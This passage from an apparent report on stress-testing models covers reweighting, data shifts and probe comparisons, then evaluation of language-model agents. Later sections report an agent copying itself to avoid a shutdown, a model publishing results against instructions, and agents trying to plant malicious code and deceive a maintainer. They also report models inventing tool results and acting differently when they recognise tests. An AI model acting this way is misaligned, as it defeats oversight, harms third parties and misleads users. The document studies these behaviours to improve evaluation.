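The method measures the size of a reweighting by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. Let $P$ be the original probabilities of the scenarios, $Q$ the new ones, $Y$ the loss and $c$ the level that counts as a failure. To make the chance of failure equal to $\pi$, the analyst solves

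$$\min_Q\;\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{P_k}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Q(Y\ge c)=\pi.$$

The solution multiplies the probability of each scenario by

$$w=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi}{P(Y\ge c)} & \text{if } Y\ge c,\\[2ex]\dfrac{1-\pi}{P(Y<c)} & \text{if } Y<c.\end{cases}$$

All failing scenarios get the same multiplier because the constraint applies only to their total probability. Giving some of them a larger multiplier than others would increase the divergence without helping to meet the constraint. The same argument applies to the scenarios without a failure. Pesenti and colleagues point out that many other measures of divergence lead to the same weights.

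Suppose the lender simulates 100,000 possible years, and losses reach $250 million in 2,000 of them. To raise the chance of failure from 2% to 10%, the lender multiplies the weight of each of those 2,000 years by five and the weight of every other year by about 0.92. If unemployment averages 9% in the failing years and 5% in the rest, its overall average rises from 5.08% to 5.4%. If inflation has the same distribution in both groups, its distribution does not change. The lender learns that its failures are associated with higher unemployment but not with inflation. Reweighting requires no new simulations, which saves a lot of time if each one is slow.

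Pesenti and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated insurer with two lines of business. A reinsurer covers up to 30 units of the insurer's total losses above 380, but it may default, and is more likely to when losses are large. If losses reach 420, the insurer bears 390 of them when the reinsurer pays in full and 405 when it pays half. The researchers used 100,000 scenarios to study what would cause a 10% increase in the loss that the insurer exceeds in one year out of ten. An analyst who varied one input at a time could easily miss the link between large losses and an unpaid claim. Reweighting whole scenarios preserves that link, because the two occur together in the simulated data.

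Reweighting also preserves mistakes in the simulation. If unemployment and house prices are wrongly modelled as independent in the lender's simulated years, they will be wrongly independent in the reweighted years too.

Reweighting also can't produce an outcome that the scenarios don't contain, so the chosen loss has to be smaller than the largest one in the original set. The lender's default rate has never exceeded about 3%, which would cost $120 million on its present loans, so reweighting its past years can't produce a loss of $250 million. Simulations with the tree model have the same limit. Those with the curved model can exceed it, but the result then depends on whether the curve is right.

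### Shifting the data instead

Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, change the cases themselves instead of their weights, so their method can produce cases that are not in the data. They limit the change using the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement needed to turn one set of data points into another. In their version, each point's movement is measured as the square of the distance it travels.

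If a tester wants to change the average of one input, the cheapest way is to shift every case by the same amount. Let $\delta_i$ be the shift in case $i$ of $n$. The average squared shift is never smaller than the square of the average shift,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i^2\;\ge\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\delta_i\Big)^2,$$

and the two are equal only if every $\delta_i$ is the same.

The analyst who took $2,500 off every applicant's income made this kind of change. If one applicant in twenty loses $50,000 instead, average income falls by the same amount, but the average squared change is twenty times as large. The method would therefore never produce the second pattern, although it looks much more like a recession.

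Monteiro and Loubes trained classifiers to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year, then shifted one input at a time. Shifting either age or education changed nearly 10% of predictions. The share of people predicted to have high incomes rose with the average age until that average was close to 50. An earlier method based on reweighting, applied to similar data, also showed a rise with age but no peak in middle age.

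In another experiment, a small neural network trained to recognise items of clothing classified 91% of test images correctly. Brightening the images changed almost 20% of its labels, while darkening them had little effect.

Tests on altered inputs measure changes in predictions, not error rates, because nobody knows the true outcome for an invented case. A sandal is still a sandal in brighter light, so a changed label probably means a new mistake or the correction of an old one. But when the tester raises an applicant's income, the applicant may become less likely to default, in which case a credit model should change its prediction.

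To keep the shifts plausible, Monteiro and Loubes restrict the new average to between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the original data. This limits the average but not individual cases. If people's ages were spread symmetrically, moving the average up to the old 95th percentile would put half the people above that percentile. The choice of shift can also make a system look better than it is. Raising everyone's capital gains made an income classifier's treatment of women and men appear more equal, even though the classifier had not changed. Evaluators should therefore be wary if a system's developer also chooses the shifts for testing it.

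### Generated X-rays against simple distortions

Few studies compare the results of a probe with what happened after the real change. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for medical images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained 18 classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, each on images from one of two makes of scanner, and measured how each performed on real images from the other make.

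They tried to predict these results with two kinds of probe. The simpler one distorted the original images directly, for example by changing their brightness, contrast or sharpness. The other used a generative model to show how each image might have looked if the other scanner had taken it. This model infers a hidden description of the image, changes the recorded scanner type, and generates a new image from the same description, so the patient's anatomy stays largely the same. It acts as a translation model because it turns a scenario ("the hospital has a different scanner") into inputs for the classifier.

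The researchers also tested classifiers on patients of the other sex, on both changes together, and on mammograms from three other scanners. The table shows how closely the predicted changes in performance matched the real ones.

| Real change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple distortion | Generated images right about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays from the other scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
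| X-rays of the other sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both changes together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammograms from other scanners | 0.69 | lower than 0.69 | 96% |

Classifiers trained on images from one make of scanner did better on images from the other. Tests on the generated images correctly predicted this improvement, but tests using simple distortions did not. That isn't surprising, since distorting an image seldom makes it easier to classify.

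The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how precisely the generated images predicted performance. It covers one scanner change that improved performance and another that reduced it, so a probe could score well just by separating the two. The rank correlation was only 0.49 for the generated images and 0.13 for the best distortion.

The generated images also did not always predict the size of the change better than the distortions did. For one make of scanner, their average error was 1.7 points on the researchers' measure of performance, compared with at least 4.1 points for the distortions. For the other make, blurring the images was about as accurate as using the generated ones. On mammograms from the Senograph 2000D scanner, the generated images underestimated the drop in performance and were hardly more accurate than the best distortion.

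Stammel and colleagues applied each distortion at a single strength, and stronger or weaker versions might have worked better. They also had to assume which attributes affect an image. The biggest limitation is that their generative model was trained on real images from the new scanners. This training didn't require pneumonia diagnoses, so a hospital with plenty of images from a new scanner but few diagnoses could use the method. It would not be usable before anyone had collected images from the scanner, and the researchers make no claim about arbitrary unseen conditions.

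The study is good evidence that translation can beat a crude direct perturbation when the translation model has data from both before and after the change. The lender's models have no data on unemployment above 6%, so the study gives little reason to trust them at 10%.

### Finding out what changed

Even a realistic perturbation can mislead testers if they reproduce the wrong change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are losing interest, and then more of them will leave. It may also fall because a database fault replaced some listening figures with zeros, although the affected subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The model's inputs can look the same in both cases.

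The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model identifies most of the people who leave and raises few false alarms. The table shows the average error of three kinds of estimate.

| What really changed | Assume no change in performance | Assume subscribers changed | Assume a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
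| A database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was correct. When the two changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same.

The proposed solution reproduces the two changes separately. It adds the known fault to older data that includes outcomes, and uses inputs the fault did not affect to reweight that data to match the current population. The researchers tested this on real loan-default data from which they had deleted some inputs. The average error in estimating the model's accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 6.7 when assuming no change. For the F1 score on the same data, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

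This kind of test can also show which fault to repair first. The researchers ran the subscriber model with several simulated faults over twelve weeks. In week 6, a failure that affected many records did little damage, while an error in classifying payment methods did much more. In week 9, the test correctly identified a mistake in currency units as the most valuable to fix. When the researchers ran the same test without adjusting for changes in the population, it suggested that fixing the mistake would make the model slightly worse.

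The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. None of the simulated faults caused the drop, and the researchers did not establish what did. Direct perturbation tests only the changes that somebody has thought to include. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault, which is harder in a real system.

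### Disabling part of a model or observing it

Researchers can also perturb a model's internal state, for example by disabling a component to see what it does. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared this with observing the component. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every invalid string failed both tests. A model could therefore score almost perfectly by either counting brackets or checking their nesting. To find out which rule each model used, the researchers tested it on new strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order.

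The researchers also looked at the models' attention heads, which determine how much weight a model gives to each symbol. Some heads treated a position differently if more brackets had closed than opened by that point, which is a sign of bad nesting. When a model had heads that did this on familiar strings, it usually applied the nesting rule to new strings, so the researchers could predict its behaviour in new conditions from its internal activity in old ones.

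The researchers tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head spread its attention evenly, which disabled the attention patterns. Models with one type of head became worse at applying the rule to new strings, as expected. But models with another, more common type became better at it, so those heads had been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would use it. In a separate experiment with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would use, but disabling it had essentially no effect.

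The effects of disabling attention in familiar conditions were also a poor guide to the effects in new ones. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was 0.24. So if disabling a component does no harm in ordinary tests, an evaluator shouldn't assume it will be unimportant after a large shift.

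This does not make observation better in general. Li and colleagues could confirm that the attention patterns were informative because they had hundreds of models and could test each one on the new strings. An evaluator usually has one large model and no such test. Their tasks were also artificial, with only a few possible rules. By contrast, a 2025 paper by Huang and co-authors, which Li and colleagues cite, found that features that cause a language model's behaviour predict its errors on new data better than features that don't. Anyone who tests a language model by steering its internal state should therefore check the results against the model's behaviour on new inputs.

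### Matching the probe to the question

No kind of probe is the most reliable for every purpose, but each suits a particular question.

| Question | Best probe | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong can a prediction be before it causes a failure? | Output perturbation | The calculation of what follows from the prediction |
| What will the system do in these conditions? | Condition perturbation | The features of the conditions that affect the system |
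| What will happen if a particular event occurs, such as 10% unemployment? | Translated-input probe | The translation model, outside the range of past data |
| Which inputs would make a failure more likely? | Reverse sensitivity test | The original scenarios, which must include some failures |

An evaluator who can set the new conditions directly, as with a broken data feed or the prices in the Fed's market shock, has no reason to add a translation model. If the conditions are too complex to create, a translation model that has learned from similar conditions elsewhere is likely to work better than arbitrarily distorting the inputs.

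Finding the breaking point first makes sense because it shows whether the translation matters. If the lender had a $500 million buffer, it would fail only at a default rate of 12.5%. Even the curved model predicts just 7.4% at 10% unemployment, so the lender wouldn't need to resolve the disagreement between its models for that scenario. With a $250 million buffer, the breaking point of 6.25% falls between the linear and curved predictions. The lender then has to find out how borrowers behave at 10% unemployment, or add at least $46 million to its buffer in case the curved model is right.

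## Testing language-model agents before conditions change

Unlike a bank supervisor, an evaluator can test a language-model agent under new conditions hundreds of times before release, and rerun a test with one detail changed. But the tests only include the evaluator's version of those conditions, and the agent may respond to features of the tests that are absent in real use.

The table orders the main kinds of test by how closely they resemble real use, except for the last, which an evaluator can combine with any of the others.

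| Test | What the evaluator changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a scenario in a prompt | The text the model reads | Everything the text leaves out, such as working tools and other people |
| Replaying real conversations | The model that writes the next reply | What users asked for, and how they had responded so far |
| Running the agent in a simulated or live environment | The tools, data and people it deals with | The model, and any part of the world the environment leaves out |
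| Altering the model's internal state | Numbers inside the model as it runs | The prompt and the environment |

### Describing the scenario in a prompt

Suppose the lender uses a language-model agent to approve loans and wants to know what the agent would do in a recession. The easiest test is to write "unemployment has reached 10%" at the top of the prompt, add some invented applications, and count the approvals. This is a translated-input probe, because the agent sees the evaluator's description of a recession instead of a real one. The test can cover events that have never happened, and the evaluator can vary one sentence at a time.

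In a real recession, though, the agent may not receive such a sentence. It would see more applicants with gaps in their pay records, and perhaps instructions from managers anxious about lending targets. An agent that turns cautious when it reads about unemployment might approve the same applicants if nobody mentioned it. The lender can check this by changing the applications and leaving the sentence out.

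Evaluators often validate one artificial test against another. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores models on 29 tasks and reports that the scores reliably predict how often each model fails in contained simulations of a loss of human control. The paper acknowledges that it relies on simulations because a real loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed. The result can help evaluators choose a test that takes fewer resources to run, but it does not show whether either set of tests predicts what happens in deployment.

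### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, use real messages instead of invented ones. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
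4. A language model with fixed instructions counts the replies that show each listed kind. Its count gives the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the team repeats the count on the new model's real conversations and compares the two.

The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

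They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and which cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one did.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the challenging prompts did. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%), about what chance would give. The sample is small, and several cases come from the same release. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

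Prompts that once caused failures can be a poor sample of what users now ask. The challenging prompts on extremism drew no unsafe replies from any of the four models, so they could not register an 18-fold rise between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. (The real rate was still only 2 per 100,000 replies after the rise.)

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast that copied the old rates would probably also correlate well, which makes the 0.91 less impressive.

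### No overall gain over assuming no change

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ against the number of replies $K$, out of $N$, that showed the misbehaviour:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big].$$

A lower score is better and means that the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its successes and its largest failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

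| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation underpredicted this behaviour 21-fold, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

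The simulation was more accurate than last month's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate changes little, last month's rate is already a close forecast, and the simulation adds errors of its own. Developers can't tell before release which categories will change, so they can't use this result to choose between the two forecasts.

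The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use but the researchers had not looked at the outcomes. The forecasts from before the release did not beat either alternative by a statistically reliable margin. The revised forecasts beat the challenging prompts, with a final p-value of 0.047, but the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

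### Where the forecasts went wrong

Williams and colleagues could separate two sources of error by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the misbehaviour rate when model $X$ replies to conversations taken from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ the real rate when people use $X$. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{old conversations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{imperfect replay}}.$$

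The old-conversations factor compares the same model on two sets of conversations in the same test set-up. The imperfect-replay factor compares GPT-5.4's replies in the test with its replies to real users, so it captures differences in the set-up, such as tools that behave differently. The two factors can cancel each other out, as translation errors and system errors can in a translated-input probe.

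Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error must have come from the set-up. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating test replies through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed.

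That is encouraging for the next ordinary release, since engineers can repair a test set-up more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. It is less encouraging for a large shift, because replay tests a new model under old conditions. If the new model can do jobs that take a day, users will start to give it such jobs, but the replayed sample will contain none. Similarly, if the lender replayed last year's applications through a new agent, it would learn how that agent differs from the old one on those applicants, few of whom had lost their jobs. Williams and colleagues also warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

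In an additional experiment, the team replayed 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent conversations to 2.44 with the older ones, which still predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. A gap of about two years therefore weakened the forecasts but did not make them useless. Outside evaluators can run this version without a company's private data. However, both sets of conversations are chat, so the comparison provides little evidence about a move from chat to agents.

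Replay also replaces only one reply at a time, so it leaves out how a user would react to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful gain from simulating more turns.

The tests also cannot reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. There is also little evidence of how well the audit for unlisted misbehaviour works. The team knows of only one new kind of misbehaviour from the period, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have caught it.

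### When a model recognises the test

Real conversations also look more like real use than invented ones do, so they may be less likely to cause evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard tests of coding, mathematics and alignment. The copies seem to have recognised the standard tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

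A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about it while taking it, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it is being overseen or scored. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs on alignment tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $a$ when it treats a situation as real and at rate $b$ when it treats it as a test, and it treats a share $t$ of situations as tests. An evaluator will measure

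$$m=t\,b+(1-t)\,a.$$

With $a=10\%$, $b=1\%$ and $t=90\%$, the measured rate is 1.9%. If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use will be about 9.6%, five times as high. Running the test more often would measure the 1.9% more precisely but would not reveal the higher rate in use.

An evaluator can sort a model's runs by whether the model called the scenario real or a test, and compare its behaviour in the two groups. This comparison is observational, so recognising the test may not be what causes any difference. A model may call a scenario real because it reasoned less carefully in that run, and careless reasoning could itself lead to misbehaviour. Health records can link blood-pressure tablets to heart disease for a similar reason, because high blood pressure leads to both. To measure the effect of recognising a test, the evaluator has to change whether the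 model recognises it, either by making the test more realistic or by altering the model.

Models may recognise that they are being tested without saying so, and counting their written remarks about testing can miss this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what models wrote about being tested with signs of recognition in their internal activity. They used six open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect, and 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 paper by Hua and co-authors. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each layer of a model, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions across the pairs, which gave a direction in that activity from "test" to "real use".

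The researchers then checked whether this direction could separate WildChat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. Every model's best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although some layers scored below 0.5. The two sets of prompts also differ in topic, style and length, and Heidari and colleagues cite a warning that such measures may partly reflect format. The matched pairs reduce this risk but may not remove it.

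At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions did not mention being tested. The internal score was barely better than a random direction at predicting which answers did, but with so few of them, a strong correlation would have been hard to find. An evaluator who reads only what a model writes could still miss a distinction that the model represents internally.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, an AI company that releases open-weight models, compares how often the company's model Beam mentioned being tested during safety tests and in responses to WildChat prompts. The rates were similar, except in tests where someone tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. Reflection treats a high rate as a warning that a test is unrealistic, but does not treat a low rate as proof that the model is unaware of being tested.

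Heidari and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Researchers still disagree about how much recognising a test usually changes a model's behaviour. The titles of two 2026 papers that Heidari and colleagues cite suggest different answers: *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* and *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*.

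### Simulated environments

An agent edits files, runs programs and contacts other systems, so a test must give it something to act on. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools.

The researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used an agent built on GPT-5.4, and replaced that model with GPT-5.5. The tool simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. To check realism, they showed a language-model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of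 them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that one judge could not tell the difference after the researchers had tuned both the judge and the simulator over eight rounds. It is better evidence that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in its own simulated sessions as it had in reality. But the original session is less useful to the simulator when a new model takes a very different path, so the simulation is likely to be least reliable when the agent's behaviour changes most.

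Reflection built its environments from scratch. In each of its 16 scenarios, the agent gets an ordinary job and comes across an opportunity to weaken some control over itself, though the job doesn't require this. Another model simulates every tool and service for up to 60 turns, then grades what happened. Reflection ran each scenario 20 times.

Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened oversight in these runs. In scenarios about staying active without permission, it committed a clear violation in 30% of the usable runs, all in one of the three scenarios. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish its job, and began copying itself elsewhere so that a copy could complete the work. If the three scenarios contributed similar numbers of runs, it did this almost every time. An average over scenarios can therefore hide a failure that is almost certain under one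 set of conditions.

Several other models scored zero in that scenario because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A zero can therefore mean that a model declined an opportunity or missed one, and a more capable successor may not miss it. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by recording whether the model noticed the interruption. Reflection also discarded runs that the grader rated as evaluation-aware. This removes some artificial behaviour, but runs in which the grader detected no awareness are not the same as a sample of real use.

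Reflection has partnered with Andon Labs, a company that tests autonomous agents, to evaluate Beam in conditions closer to real use. Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office, where it sets prices, finds suppliers and deals with employees. Spending caps and human approval of bank transfers limit what it can do, so the testers count what it attempts as well as what it achieves. The trial was still under way when Reflection published its report. A single shop produces only one sequence of events, which can't be repeated, so Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments into simulations that evaluators can rerun with different safeguards and models.

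### A model that kept working for longer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when task length changed. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods and gave some employees monitored access. During this use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel.

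Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. The restrictions therefore had a good record partly because earlier models stopped early.

Task length can matter even if an agent's behaviour at each step stays the same. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and the chances are independent, a task of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of including a harmful one, and a task of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance. This calculation leaves out two problems that OpenAI found. Its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and a series of actions could lead to an outcome nobody would approve even when each action looked acceptable.

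OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July had seen no serious failure of the safeguards in several weeks.

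OpenAI gives no rates. Tests built from known failures are also a better check on those failures than on new ones. Replaying an incident does not always reproduce the model's original action, partly because the model's outputs are random and partly because engineers cannot fully rebuild the original environment. One clean replay is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a model repeats a misbehaviour in only 30% of replays without the safeguard, a single replay has a 70% chance of looking clean even if the safeguard does nothing. Ten replays would all look clean by chance only about 3% of the time.

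### Agents on the live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, met a similar problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

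In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the attempt the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that nobody had told to deceive.

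AISI allowed open internet access in earlier tests because it judged the risk acceptable with the models it was testing then. It says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its good record with open access came from tests of less capable agents.

Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These counts are not estimates of how often the models would do this in use, because the public versions have filters. Some runs also contained a mistake that led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents acted this way in some correctly configured runs too. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, which changed the test conditions for those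 agents.

AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in an exercise. If an agent thought the maintainer was fictional, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do for an ordinary user. The maintainer would have faced the same malicious code whatever the agent believed. Tests for evaluation awareness can easily miss the hazard of an agent mistaking real use for a test, because they usually look for the opposite mistake.

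Tests that more closely resemble real use can do more harm. AISI will now require a specific justification for giving agents internet access, monitor agents while they work, and check that each task has a permitted solution. Finer control over which sites an agent can reach may preserve most of a similar test's realism at much lower risk.

### Steering a model to act as if deployed

Researchers can also try to remove evaluation awareness from inside a model. In steering, they add a fixed direction to its internal activity while it runs:

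$$h'=h+\alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the activity at one layer, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ runs from "test" to "real use", steering is a condition perturbation that sets the model's recognition from outside while the scenario stays the same. Heidari and colleagues cite the paper by Hua and co-authors, which reports that such steering can reduce evaluation-aware behaviour and make a model's outputs more like those in deployment.

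Their own experiments partly support this. They steered four models towards "test" and had another model score how much awareness each answer showed, from 0 to 3. The average rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effects were irregular, and some settings produced empty answers. Steering towards "real use" did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero.

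Steering a model along this direction can therefore influence what it writes about being tested, but the experiments did not measure whether a steered model acts as it would in deployment. A model that stops mentioning the test may still be treating it as a test.

Steering can also fail when the prompt changes. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods on six open models in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They fixed each method's strength in advance, as a developer would have to in practice. In one task, steering was supposed to make Llama-2-7B-Chat hallucinate less. A method similar to the one Heidari and colleagues used raised the model's score from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model a role to play. Another method lowered the original score to 0.36. Some methods also made models worse at unrelated tasks.

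These were small, older models answering multiple-choice questions, and none of the tasks concerned evaluation awareness. The results are still a reason to check each use of steering, because a model that misbehaves more after steering may have become less aware of the test or less competent. An evaluator can add a random direction of the same size to see whether any disturbance has the same effect, and can confirm that the steered model still performs ordinary tasks.

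A stronger check would use behaviour common enough to measure in real conversations. Suppose a model misstates tool results in 0.2% of real replies but almost never in a handcrafted test. If steering brings the test rate close to the rate in real conversations with similar requests, and does the same for several other behaviours, the evaluator has some reason to trust steered tests for failures too rare to appear in replay. If the rates stay far apart, the steered test has not reproduced deployment even in conditions where the real rate is known.
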